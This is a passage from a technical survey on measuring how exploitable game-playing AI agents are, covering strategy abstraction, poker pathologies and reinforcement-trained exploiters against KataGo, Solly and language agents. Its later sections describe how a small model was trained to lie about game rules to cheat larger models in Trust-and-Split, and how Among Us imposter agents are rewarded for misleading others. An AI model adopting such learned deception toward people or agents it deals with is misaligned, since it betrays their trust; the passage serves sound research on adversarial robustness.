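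Playing against an adversarial opponent can show that a model loses something, but a gap between the model's behaviour and the equilibrium can't show this alone, particularly outside zero-sum games. In a public goods game, for example, four players each have 10 coins, and the software multiplies whatever they contribute by 1.6 and shares it equally. In equilibrium nobody contributes, and each player ends with 10. If all four contribute everything, each ends with 16. If only one does, that player ends with 4 and the others with 14. A player who contributes everything is equally far from equilibrium in both cases, but ends with fewer than 10 coins only when the others contribute nothing.

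Language agents sometimes gain by deviating from equilibrium. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), bidding agents received prompts encouraging them to signal cooperation with low bids. They lowered their bids together, and both did better than in equilibrium. Systematic deviation can therefore reflect either a serious weakness or successful cooperation. The wasteful outcomes in the workshop abstract are a separate matter, since both sides can lose from a bad deal without either exploiting the other.

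### The strategy a model states and the one it plays

In *Failure to Mix* (2025), models worked out the correct mixed strategy for a version of matching pennies but failed to follow it. The exploitability of a written strategy, which Nie and colleagues measure, can therefore be much lower than that of the model's actual moves.

In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested the two abilities separately on six models. In one task, Foster told each model to choose an option with a given probability, such as one third. No model did this reliably without a random-number tool, even when shown its own earlier choices. The models came much closer to the stated probabilities when they had the tool.

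The other task was a matching-pennies game with unequal prizes. The row player earns a base prize for losing and twice that for winning, except that winning with Top against the column player's Left pays up to eight times the base. In equilibrium the row player still chooses Top half the time, because its mix of moves must leave the column player indifferent between Left and Right. At the highest prize, the models with reasoning turned on chose Top 95 to 99.7 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for human players in an earlier experiment.

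An opponent who knows about this can exploit it. With a base prize of $10, a row player who always chooses Top earns $10 per game against a column player who always answers Right, compared with an average of $18.75 in equilibrium. A random-number tool doesn't help a model that has decided on the wrong probabilities, and Foster reports that most of the models remained exploitable with the tool available. If a developer has software draw the moves from the strategy a model writes down, the relevant figure is the exploitability of that written strategy.

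### Wording and labels

Changing the names of the moves can change how a model plays, even when the game stays the same. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), the larger models nearly always cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma when the moves were called Cooperate and Defect, but played a noisy mix when they were called Circle and Square. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* used this effect deliberately and searched all 325 pairs of capital letters for labels that would give a model starting probabilities close to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. In matching pennies, those probabilities correspond to exploitabilities of 0.5, 0 and 0.5.

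The language of the prompt also affects how a model plays. In *Skill Issue*, a small Gemma model bet the queen in Kuhn poker 41.6 percent of the time in Malay and 63.3 percent in Hebrew. In equilibrium neither player bets a queen, because a jack would fold and a king would call. Each such bet by the first player loses an average of a sixth of a chip against an equilibrium opponent. If the measured rates applied to the opening bets of an otherwise perfect player, it would lose an extra 0.023 chips per hand in Malay and 0.035 in Hebrew against that opponent, and at least as much against a best responder.

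Researchers often deal with label effects by randomising. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), for example, draws one of six pairs of letters for each trial and shuffles the order of the options every round. This is sensible for finding out whether a model tends to cooperate, but it can hide exploitability. When the prizes in Foster's game were equal, a Gemma model playing as row chose whichever option came first in the prompt in all 1,440 answers. Each move came first in half the prompts, so the combined frequencies were exactly 50–50. Exploitability calculated from those frequencies is 0, although an opponent who knew the order could win every game.

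In general, if a tester measures a policy π_w under each wording w,

e(average of the π_w) ≤ average of the e(π_w)

because a responder to the average has to use one reply for every wording. Which side of this inequality applies depends on what the opponent can know. If the software shuffles the options privately before each move, the opponent cannot see the order, and the lower figure is correct. The shuffling then does the mixing that the model fails to do. If every copy of the agent uses the same fixed prompt, an opponent can learn its habits, and the tester should calculate exploitability for that prompt alone.

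Rewording the rules can also have a large effect. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) compared three descriptions of a bluffing game and found that wording had a larger effect than anything else it varied. The size and cause of the effect are uncertain because each condition had only 10 games and only one description used the word "bluff".

### Memory across rounds

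Sampling each answer in a new conversation measures the model as a player with no memory. An agent that plays many rounds usually has the earlier ones in its prompt, and its next move may depend on them. A model that alternates between heads and tails would play heads half the time, but an opponent who noticed the pattern would win every round.

An exact calculation for repeated play has to treat each history as a separate information set. A round of matching pennies has four possible outcomes, so ten rounds have 4^10, or about a million, possible histories. The tester then has to return to searching for opponents or sampling a small part of the game.

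Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, had language models play repeated two-move games against a fixed opponent, as well as a larger version of Kuhn poker and a hidden-identity word game. They trained linear probes, which are simple predictors, to read information about the opponent from a model's internal activations. In four of five comparisons, the probes were more accurate than the model's own statements. The estimates moved further from what probability theory would justify as rounds accumulated, and Sobotka and colleagues warn that short tests can conceal failures late in a game.

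They also found that choosing the best move given the probes' estimates would have raised the model's payoff in about 95 percent of games. This is strong evidence that the models miss opportunities, but it does not measure exploitability, since even an equilibrium player can miss chances to profit from a weak opponent.

Memory can also reverse the effect of move names. *Position* (2024) tested older models such as Llama-3 70B and found that the usual names for moves often helped early in a repeated game and hurt later. A one-round test using those names could therefore overstate how well a model would play over a long match.

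### From small games to free text

Low exploitability in a well-known small game is weak evidence that an agent is hard to exploit in free text. The model that Nie and colleagues tested was perfect on textbook games but failed on most random ones, so a low exploitability in Kuhn poker could partly reflect memorised solutions. Free-text moves also carry more information than the fixed moves of a small game. An agent might bluff exactly as often as it should in Kuhn poker, but if it words its bluffs differently from its honest claims, an opponent who notices could win easily.

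A bad score is more informative than a good one, provided the test uses the same prompt as the free-text game. Suppose an agent plays Kuhn poker with a chat message before each hand. The tester can make the opponent send "good luck" every time, sample the agent's moves with that message in its prompt, and calculate the best response. An opponent could also do this in the full game, so the best response's winnings are a valid lower bound on the agent's exploitability there. If the tester removes the chat, the agent sees a different prompt and may play differently, so the result no longer bounds its exploitability in the full game.

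Small games are also useful for checking the approximate methods. A tester can train an adversary or search for prompts against an agent in Kuhn poker, then compare the winnings with the exact maximum. An adversary that wins only a third of that maximum in a game with 12 information sets is unlikely to get closer to the maximum when the moves are free text.

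## Grouping utterances into strategic intents

A computer can find an exact solution to a small game because the list of moves is short. Some researchers therefore shorten the list of moves in a free-text game by grouping messages by strategic intent, meaning what a message does in the game whatever its wording, such as accusing a player or claiming a role. They then solve a reduced game in which each move is an intent, and a language model turns the chosen intent into words.

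The Werewolf agents in *Strategy Adaptation in Large Language Model Werewolf Agents* (2025) choose between only two intents, the hand-written strategies Support and Attack. Cicero, Meta's program for Diplomacy with messages, used planned moves on the board as its intents and wrote messages to fit them. Latent Space Policy Optimization (LSPO), which Xu and colleagues developed for Werewolf, instead builds its list of intents from the agent's own messages.

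### Latent Space Policy Optimization

Xu and colleagues use a seven-player game. Two werewolves know each other and secretly kill a player each night. The other five are a seer, who can check one player's role each night; a doctor, who can protect one player; and three ordinary villagers. By day the survivors each speak once, then vote on whom to eliminate. Votes and night actions are already chosen from short lists, so LSPO groups only the speeches.

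The method begins with 1,000 games that a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, plays against itself. At each speaking turn, the model is prompted to write three strategically different speeches, and the software picks one at random. An embedding model converts every speech into 1,536 numbers, so that speeches with similar meanings get similar numbers. K-means clustering then groups the speeches by the similarity of their numbers. The first round uses three groups for the werewolves and two for every other role.

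The next stage replaces each speech with its group and looks for a good policy in the reduced game. It uses counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which keeps a running total for each option of how much more that option would have earned than the current policy did:

R_t(a) = R_(t−1)(a) + u(a) − u(σ_t)

Here u(a) is the payoff from choosing group a, and u(σ_t) is the payoff from the current policy. The new policy plays each group in proportion to its regret and never plays groups with negative regret. Regrets of 3, 1 and −2 therefore give probabilities of 75, 25 and 0 percent. Even the reduced game is too large to search completely, so a neural network estimates the regrets from sampled games. Xu and colleagues call the resulting policies near-optimal, but CFR's guarantee of converging to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games doesn't extend to a game with seven players.

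The last stage retrains the language model with Direct Preference Optimization, which takes pairs of texts and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. The software prefers the candidate speech whose group has the better regret. The paper says that lower regret is better, but under its own formula higher regret is better, so one of the two is probably a slip. The retrained model plays another 1,000 games, and the software sorts its speeches into one more group per role than before. By the third round there are five groups for the werewolves and four for each of the other roles.

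The groups changed during training. In the first round, one group of werewolf speeches consisted of players accidentally admitting that they were werewolves. This group later disappeared, and new ones formed in which werewolves posed as the seer with invented results or defended the other werewolf. The seer learned to ask all the villagers to vote for the same suspect.

Retraining loses some of what the solver found. A preference pair contains no frequencies, so a policy that plays one group 75 percent of the time and another 25 percent becomes a preference for the first. Language models also struggle to keep to set frequencies, as Foster found, and *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) notes that even a model that writes accurate poker commentary can fail at this. Two speeches in the same group have the same regret, so retraining cannot favour the better wording.

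Xu and colleagues tested the agent from each round in 100 games against the final agent. Over the rounds, the win rate rose from 54 to 63 to 73 percent as the werewolves, and from 18 to 23 to 27 percent as the villagers. Averaged over both sides, the final agent won 50 percent. An earlier method from the same group won 47 percent, an agent with 13 fixed intents modelled on Cicero won 44, and two prompt-only agents won 38 each. The reported spreads are around 10 points, so the lead over the next-best agent is weak evidence that the final agent is stronger. These results don't measure the final agent's exploitability, because they are win rates against one fixed opponent and nobody trained an opponent to beat the final agent.

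### Dialogue as a game over instructions

Gemp and colleagues don't sort messages after a model has written them. In their framework, the move is the instruction that the model receives before it writes. They represent a dialogue as a game tree with three kinds of points:

- At a decision point, a player picks an instruction from a list, such as "use a submissive tone".
- At a chance point, a language model writes a message under that instruction. The randomness in its wording plays the same role as the shuffle in poker.
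- At an ending, a second language model reads the dialogue and estimates each player's payoff.

The instructions specified a tone when the players traded fruit, a day to propose when they scheduled meetings, and a style of argument when they debated. CFR then calculated how often to use each instruction at each decision point, and the software added the chosen instruction to the model's prompt.

By the second model's estimates, a player who switched from an unguided model to the solver's policy gained 0.106 in debates, 0.037 in scheduling and 0.038 in fruit trading. These gains are about four times the NashConv that remained when both players followed the solver's policy.

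The messages often didn't match the instructions. Gemp and colleagues had the larger of their two models identify the instruction behind each message it had written. It was right 47 percent of the time in debates and 43 percent in fruit trading, where chance is 33 percent, and 26 percent in scheduling, where chance is 14 percent. It recognised "submissive" only 17 percent of the time. The solver's calculation is still valid, because an instruction's payoff is whatever follows when the model receives it. But a result that favours "submissive" may be weak evidence about the effect of submissive messages.

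Errors in the payoffs are more serious. In scheduling, the payoff model gave the wrong sign 12 percent of the time. In one fruit trade, it reported a deal while the players were still haggling. A solver will recommend an instruction that tends to produce such errors.

Several later projects extend the approach. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) combines a game solver with a search for better prompts, and *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games* (2025) defines equilibrium directly over the prompts that players choose. *Abstraction Agent* (2026) uses language models to identify a game's important features from its written rules, but it groups the information players hold, not their messages.

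### A worked example with three intents

Suppose two suspects each send one message to a judge at the same moment, and the judge clears one of them. The cleared suspect gets 1 and the other gets −1. A message can accuse the other suspect, claim a trusted role or deflect the question. A tester has language models play 100 games for each pair of different intents and estimates the target's average payoff:

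| Target's intent | Opponent accuses | Opponent claims | Opponent deflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuse | 0 | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| Claim | +0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Deflect | −0.2 | +0.4 | 0 |
| Accuse 60%, claim 20%, deflect 20% | +0.04 | −0.16 | +0.04 |

Both suspects have the same options, so the value of the game is 0. The last row describes a target that accuses too often. The best response to it is to claim every time, which wins 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.16 per game, so the target's exploitability in the reduced game is 0.16.

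A solver's strategy for the target would be to accuse 40 percent of the time, claim 20 percent and deflect 40 percent. Every reply then has an average payoff of 0, so the target's exploitability in the reduced game is 0. Its exploitability in the full game could still be high, for three reasons.

**The opponent may use a message outside the groups.** Suppose an opponent demands evidence, which nobody did in the games that produced the table. The target then averages −0.5 when it accuses, −0.1 when it claims and +0.3 when it deflects, and the solver's policy loses 0.10 per game against this opponent. A target that accuses 20 percent of the time, claims 20 percent and deflects 60 percent has an exploitability of 0.04 in the reduced game, which is worse than the solver's policy. But it wins 0.06 against the demand for evidence, so its exploitability stays at 0.04 when that intent is added. The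 reduced game therefore ranks the two targets in the wrong order.

Gemp and colleagues' solution changed when they added moves. They had a model propose new tones for the fruit trade, tested each against the current equilibrium and added the best one to the list. At first, "submissive" was the most probable tone, but after three additions the equilibrium favoured "assertive", "angry" and "enthusiastic", two of which were not on the original list. *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (2026) reports a similar problem from a competition in bargaining, negotiation and persuasion, where a solver chose the numbers and a language model wrote the messages. The solvers were fairly easy to build, and the main difficulty was that opponents behaved in ways the solvers' assumptions ruled out.

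**Wording may matter within a group.** Suppose accusations that mention a specific detail win 0.1 per game against the solver's policy, while vaguer ones lose 0.1. The table averages them to 0, but an opponent could win 0.1 per game by always including a detail.

*The Stackelberg Speaker* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to rewrite Werewolf messages. Before each message, the agent lists replies it wants and doesn't want from the next player. The rewriter earns a reward when its version makes the wanted replies more likely and the unwanted ones less likely, as judged by a separate frozen model. In 500 games among randomly mixed agents, adding the rewriter to LSPO raised its win rate from 38.6 to 44.7 percent overall, and from 72.8 to 84.2 percent as a werewolf. However, the training did not stop the rewriter from changing what a message claimed, so some of the improvement may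 come from a change of intent.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*. They replayed days from 30 Werewolf games with one speaker's messages rewritten in simpler, richer or more polite language, and checked that the game content stayed the same. Over 4,335 replays, other players' trust in the speaker did not change. Simpler or richer language changed about 4 percentage points more votes than a neutral paraphrase did, but no effect on votes was significant after correction for multiple tests. Even rerunning a day without rewriting changed 14.2 percent of the votes.

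This is good evidence that ordinary differences in style matter little, at least for the one model that played every seat. It is weaker evidence about exploitability, because the best responder uses whichever wording works best, and an average over all wordings can hide a rare one that works very well.

The payoffs in the table are estimates, and with 100 games per pair of intents, their typical error is about 0.1. If the tester measured the payoff for accusing against deflecting as +0.3 when it was really +0.2, the solver would choose accuse, claim and deflect with probabilities of 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11. This policy would have an exploitability of 0 under the estimated table, but an opponent who always deflects would win an average of 0.036 per game. The solver fits the errors in the table along with the real payoffs, much as a responder fits the noise in a target's sampled answers.

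### Abstraction pathologies in poker

The natural remedy is a longer list of intents. Poker researchers had the same hope for their own reduced games, which they call abstractions. Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009), in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*, tested it on versions of Leduc poker small enough for exact calculation. In one version players could choose among 12 bet sizes. The researchers solved reduced games with fewer sizes and then calculated the first player's exploitability in the full game, in thousandths of a chip per hand:

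| Bets the player may make | Opponent limited to the same bets | Opponent may make any bet |
|---|---|---|
| All-in | 238.0 | 5.7 |
| Pot, all-in | 373.3 | 2.8 |
| Pot, double pot, all-in | 255.4 | 0.4 |
| Half pot, pot, double pot, all-in | 94.0 | 0.4 |

When the solver limited both players' bets, adding a pot-sized bet made the player more exploitable, and so did allowing both a pot-sized and a double-pot bet. Under these limits, the player was least exploitable with the longest list of allowed bets, but a player who could only go all-in was far less exploitable when the solver let its opponent bet freely.

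Waugh and colleagues explain the mechanism with a game small enough to work by hand. The player's options are A and B, the opponent's are a, b, c and d, and the numbers are the player's payoffs:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

If the reduced game contains only B and c, the player chooses B, which guarantees at least 5 in the full game, close to the full game's value of about 5.33. If the researcher adds A, the solver switches to it because A earns 8 against c. In the full game, an opponent can then play d and hold the player to 0. Adding A makes the player more exploitable because the solver chooses it against an opponent who cannot play d.

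A solver can also return different policies for the same reduced game. In a reduced game with fixed bets and grouped cards, the solver found an equilibrium whose exploitability in the full game was 345.7 thousandths of a small bet. Another equilibrium of that reduced game had a full-game exploitability of 232.9. Both policies are unexploitable in the reduced game, so an exploitability score calculated there could not distinguish them.

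LSPO adds a group for every role in each round, so both sides' lists grow together, as in the middle column of the betting table. Adding groups therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent becomes harder to exploit. LSPO's rising win rates are encouraging, but poker programs improved in the same way. Waugh and colleagues note that the team with the largest reduced game usually won the annual computer poker competition. Programs from that competition still lost heavily to local best response.

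Waugh and colleagues also prove that if the opponent can make every move of the full game, giving the player more options never makes the solution more exploitable. This is why the right-hand column of the table never rises. They add that solving a game with even one unrestricted player is usually infeasible. For a language agent, the unrestricted opponent would need to be able to write any message.

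### When the reduced game gives a valid lower bound

A tester who wants to measure exploitability should restrict the opponent and leave the target alone. An opponent that picks from three intents and has a frozen model write the messages is a legal player in the full game. If the target reads those messages and replies in its own words, the opponent's average winnings are a lower bound on the target's exploitability, as with any other legal opponent. (This assumes a game of value 0, or players who swap seats.)

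According to the table in the example, claiming every time will win 0.16 from the target that accuses too often. This figure isn't a bound, because it depends on estimated payoffs and assumes that the target's real messages behave like the ones in the table. To get a bound, the tester has to play this strategy against the real target in fresh games. If it wins 0.11 per game over 1,000 games, the typical error is about 0.03, and subtracting twice that leaves a cautious lower bound of about 0.05.

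Those games must also be scored with their true payoffs. In Gemp and colleagues' fruit trades, software could calculate each player's gain from the goods traded. If a tester scores the games with a second model instead, the winning opponent may have won only by confusing the scorer. A debate is different if the rules make a model judge's verdict final, because misleading the judge is then a legitimate way to win.

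The bound can be far too low if the list of intents leaves out those the target handles worst. A tester can raise the bound by giving the opponent intents that the target's developers did not use in training. The list can be as long as the budget for games allows, provided the tester scores the chosen intent on new games to avoid selection bias.

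## Opponents trained to beat a frozen agent

An opponent that picks from a list of intents can find only the weaknesses that the list covers. A tester can instead let the opponent write its own messages and train it by reinforcement learning to get the highest reward it can against the target. Such an opponent is called an exploiter, and training one is the closest practical substitute for calculating a best response. Researchers have used this method longest in Go and have recently applied it to language agents that bargain or try to identify a traitor.

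### The training loop

A typical run goes as follows:

1. Freeze the target. The tester fixes its weights, its prompt, and settings such as how long it may reason before each move.
2. Choose a model for the exploiter and write its prompt.
3. Have the exploiter play a batch of games against the target.
4. Adjust the exploiter's weights so that the messages and moves that paid off become more probable. Only the exploiter's own moves serve as training data, because the aim is to beat the target and not to imitate it.
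5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, plotting both players' average payoffs against the number of training steps.
6. Freeze the exploiter too, and score it on new games.

Step 4 usually relies on a policy gradient, which moves the exploiter's weights θ in proportion to

Σ over turns t of A_t × ∇ log σ_θ(m_t | h_t)

Here m_t is what the exploiter wrote on turn t, and h_t is everything it had seen by then. The gradient ∇ log σ_θ is the direction to move the weights to make m_t more probable. The advantage A_t is how much better than usual the exploiter did after writing m_t, so the update makes m_t more probable when A_t is positive and less probable when it is negative.

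*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) uses groups of games with identical deals and compares the exploiter's score in each game with its average score in the others. If the exploiter earns 300, 400, 400 and 500 in a group of four games, the advantage of the last game is 500 − 366.7 = 133.3. A lucky deal can't explain this difference, so it is credited to the exploiter's messages in that game.

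In a zero-sum game, one player's payoff determines the other's, but in bargaining it may not, so the tester has to look at both payoff curves. If the exploiter's payoff rises while the target's stays level, the exploiter may only have learned the rules. If both rise, the players have found a way to cooperate. The worrying pattern is a rising payoff for the exploiter and a falling one for the target. Step 6 matters because selection bias makes the highest point on a noisy curve overstate the exploiter's true payoff.

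### Choices that change the result

The outcome depends on the exploiter's model, its training budget, the number of random seeds and its starting prompt.

A small exploiter model may be unable to write a convincing lie, but a larger one needs more compute per game, so the same budget covers fewer games. Most testers penalise the exploiter for drifting too far from the original language model, which keeps its messages readable and rules out exploits written in gibberish.

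How long the exploiter trains can reverse a test's conclusion. In one experiment by Piche and colleagues, the exploiter started to profit only after about 150 steps. A tester who had stopped at 100 would have reported that the target resisted exploitation.

The random seed fixes the chance events in a training run, and the same setup can produce a winning opponent with one seed and fail with another. A single success is enough for a lower bound on exploitability, although a failed seed, like any failed search, proves little. The share of seeds that succeed roughly indicates how easy the exploit is to find.

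The exploiter's prompt matters because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the exploiter already shows sometimes. Suppose an exploiter plays 64 games of ten rounds at each training step and writes one message per round. In 50 steps it writes 32,000 messages. A trick that the untrained model tries once in 100,000 messages has about a 27 percent chance of appearing at all. If a prompt that mentions bluffing made the trick a hundred times more common, it would appear about 32 times, which would give training examples to reinforce.

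### Exploiters against KataGo

KataGo is the strongest publicly available Go program, and with enough search it plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained exploiters against frozen copies of it. The exploiters had no access to KataGo's weights, but they could query its network for move probabilities in any position, and they used these to predict its replies while searching ahead.

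An exploiter that starts from random weights and loses every game has little to learn from, so Wang and colleagues first trained theirs against an early version of KataGo and moved to a stronger one whenever the exploiter's win rate passed a threshold. They then increased KataGo's search, measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move.

The first exploiter won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 percent of the compute used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to pass early, when the software's scoring rules favoured the exploiter. Timbers and colleagues' Go exploiter had benefited from the same kind of scoring quirk. When Wang and colleagues prevented KataGo from passing while the result was still undecided, the first exploiter lost all 1,000 test games.

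They then trained a second exploiter against the patched program, using about 14 percent of KataGo's training compute. It lured KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo typically rated its chance of winning above 99 percent until just before the capture, often only one move before. The second exploiter won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against the unpatched program at 4,096 visits, where KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans. At ten million visits, when each move takes over an hour on a powerful home computer, the exploiter still won 72 percent of 50 games.

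The exploiter loses to human amateurs, so it is not a better Go player than KataGo overall. A tester could always beat a program by training another one long enough to play better, and Wang and colleagues tracked the exploiter's compute partly to rule out that explanation.

People can also use the exploit. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the ring pattern from the exploiter's game records and played it without computer help. He won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on an online Go server. He won even after giving the bot nine free stones, an advantage that would let a human professional beat almost any opponent. He also beat Leela Zero, another superhuman program, whereas the trained exploiter won only 6.1 percent of its games against it without further training. An exploiter may therefore do poorly against a second target only because it can't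 adapt its attack the way a person who understands it can.

### Attempts to defend KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions with a ring attack under way. By May 2023, the original exploiter won none of 50 games against the new network, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the exploiter further against the newer networks, and it won 47 percent of 400 games at 4,096 visits.

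Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own continued training on ring positions. The second was to train an exploiter and KataGo in turn for nine rounds, so that each version of KataGo learned to beat the latest exploiter. The third was a new Go program built on a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, in case KataGo's type of network caused the weakness. They then trained new exploiters against each defended program. The table also includes the undefended 2022 network. The lower bounds assume that a win scores 1 and a loss −1, and that the players swap colours.

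| Target | Visits per move | Exploiter's win rate | Lower bound on exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97.3% | 0.95 |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 512 | 91% | 0.82 |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more attack positions | 65,536 | 56% | 0.12 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 512 | 81% | 0.62 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | None |
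| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% | 0.56 |

The exploiter's 42 percent win rate gives no bound on the target's exploitability, because a copy of the target would win half its games. It still suggests a weakness in the target, since the exploiter's strategy is poor by ordinary standards.

Most of the successful exploiters used variations on the ring attack, with a differently shaped ring or different stones inside it. Tseng and colleagues say that people find all the variations about equally easy to defend against, but training KataGo on one variation did not protect it from the next. The exploiter with the 91 percent win rate used a new attack, getting KataGo to give away two stones that it couldn't win back because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position.

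The nine-round experiment also shows how a weak exploiter can make a target look safe. The fifth, sixth and eighth exploiters did badly against the versions of KataGo they trained on, which made those versions look robust. But the ninth exploiter beat every version, even with heavy search, so Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier three got stuck in training. They also trained a separate exploiter against the final version, starting from one that could barely beat an undefended KataGo, and it stalled at a 4 percent win rate at 4,096 visits. A tester who tried only that exploiter would have missed the weakness that let the ninth win 42 percent of its games at sixteen times as much search.

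Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as patching them. However, the ninth exploiter used only 26 percent of the compute that had gone into its target, including KataGo's original training. The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their results don't show how later versions of KataGo would fare.

### Trust-and-Split

The clearest case in free text comes from Trust-and-Split, a bargaining game that Piche and colleagues introduced in November 2025. Two players divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. Each round, both players privately receive rock, paper or scissors, and their hands always differ. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other, so the players have to talk to find out who values the coins more.

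Each player sends one message, and then both state at the same time how many coins they want to keep. If the two requests add up to ten or less, both players get what they asked for. If they add up to more, the software divides the coins in proportion to the requests:

coins for player A = 10 × x_A / (x_A + x_B)

Here x_A and x_B are the two requests. Both hands and both requests become public before the next round, so a player can see whether the other was honest.

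When both players are honest and cooperative, the player with the winning hand asks for all ten coins and the other asks for none. The first gets 10 × 10 = 100 points and the second gets 0. Each player holds the winning hand half the time, so each averages 50 points per round. When both are greedy, each asks for all ten coins and gets five. Five coins are worth 50 points to the player with the winning hand and 5 to the other, so each averages 27.5 points per round.

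The same arithmetic gives the payoffs when an exploiter meets an honest, cooperative target:

| Exploiter's behaviour | Exploiter's average | Target's average |
|---|---|---|
| Honest and cooperative | 50 | 50 |
| Always asks for ten coins | 52.5 | 25 |
| Always asks for ten, and convinces the target that it holds the winning hand | 55 | 0 |

No opponent can average more than 55 points per round, because that is what a player gets by taking every coin. An exploiter can therefore gain at most 5 points per round over honest cooperation, while the target can lose all 50. The exploiter's payoff alone would badly understate the damage. Successful lying adds 2.5 points to what a greedy exploiter earns, but it lowers the target's payoff by another 25.

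### Exploiting GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5 Nano

The first version of the paper reported an experiment on GPT-5 Nano, and a later revision added one on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters. In both, the exploiter was Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

Piche and colleagues ran three seeds against GPT-OSS-120B, and the exploiter learned to take advantage of the target after roughly 50 training steps. When it held a losing hand, it would misstate the rules, claiming for example that scissors beats rock, and ask for most of the coins. GPT-OSS-120B accepted the claim and the split. In the exchange that Piche and colleagues examined, GPT-OSS-120B had reasoned about the arithmetic and had not considered that the other player might be lying.

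The failure is striking because the target could have caught the lie from common knowledge and would have seen both hands when the round ended. But the result measures the model with that prompt and at its low reasoning setting, and more reasoning might have been enough to catch the lie. If the game forbade false claims about its rules, a tester would have to train the exploiter again, though the table suggests that a trusting target could still lose half its points to a simply greedy opponent.

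GPT-5 Nano is the smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-5 family. Because OpenAI charges for access and limits the rate of use, Piche and colleagues ran only one seed. While still learning the game, the exploiter did worse than the target. After about 150 steps it began to profit, again by misstating which hand wins, and the gap kept growing. The run took about 56 hours on a single H100 chip and cost roughly $300 in OpenAI fees.

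A single seed doesn't show how reliably such a run would find the weakness. The gap was still widening, so a longer run would probably have produced a larger one. Piche and colleagues go too far in concluding from this evidence that even state-of-the-art closed models are open to this kind of exploitation, since GPT-5 Nano was well below the strongest closed models of its time. The evidence better supports the conclusion that a small team with one chip can train a 7-billion-parameter model to cheat a much larger one.

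The same method failed against cooperative agents that Piche and colleagues had trained to resist exploitation. This failure is more informative than most because the method's success elsewhere shows that the exploiter could learn a profitable trick when one was available.

### Solly, a Liar's Poker player

Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning*, trained exploiters against Solly, a program that learned Liar's Poker through self-play. Solly is a small neural network that chooses from a fixed list of moves, so no language is involved. Each player holds a private hand of digits, and players take turns bidding on how often a digit appears across all the hands, such as "four 2s". Others can raise the bid or challenge it. If everyone challenges, the bidder may change the bid once. The bidder collects 1 from each other player if the bid is right and pays each of them 1 if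 it is wrong.

The main test used three players with three digits each. Dewey and colleagues froze Solly at various stages of its training. For each stage, they trained a separate exploiter for each seat, with copies of the frozen Solly in the other two. The exploiters trained for a million steps each using deep Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of every available move and picks the move with the highest estimate. The exploiters earned about 1.0 per round against a Solly with 10,000 steps of training and about 0.25 against later versions. A player who won every round with a successful bid would earn 2 per round.

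Since the payoffs add up to zero, three copies of Solly average 0 across the seats. A player who switched from Solly's policy to the exploiter's would therefore gain about 0.25 per round, and the two remaining copies would each lose about 0.125.

Dewey and colleagues describe the 0.25 as a lower bound, and they made some effort to check that their exploiters weren't too weak. A network with hidden layers four times as large did no better, and the results were similar in every seat. The 1.0 against the early Solly shows that the method can find large weaknesses. But all the exploiters used the same learning method, and the larger network rules out only size as the obstacle. Solly may, in part, have become harder for these exploiters to beat while keeping other weaknesses, as happened with the weaker exploiter in Anthony and colleagues' Diplomacy tests.

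In the two-player version, an exploiter won 0.12 per hand from Solly over 1,000 hands, with a standard error of 0.03. Veteran Wall Street players won 0.04 per hand over 100 hands, with a standard error of 0.10, so their result is consistent with no advantage. With three digits per player, this version has only 18 possible bids, and an exact best response could probably be computed with the techniques that poker researchers used for limit hold'em. That calculation would show how much of Solly's weakness the trained exploiters missed.

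### Imposters in Among Us

*Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses a text version of the party game *Among Us*. Four crewmates move between rooms and complete tasks while one imposter tries to kill them. When a crewmate reports a body, the players discuss it, with two turns each to say a sentence, and then vote on whom to eject. The crewmates win if they finish their tasks or eject the imposter.

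The crewmates were copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. During training, a crewmate earned a reward when its message made the other crewmates more confident about who the real imposter was. Sarkar and colleagues reversed this reward for the imposters, so an imposter earned more by misleading the crewmates. The two sides took turns training, each against an earlier version of the other.

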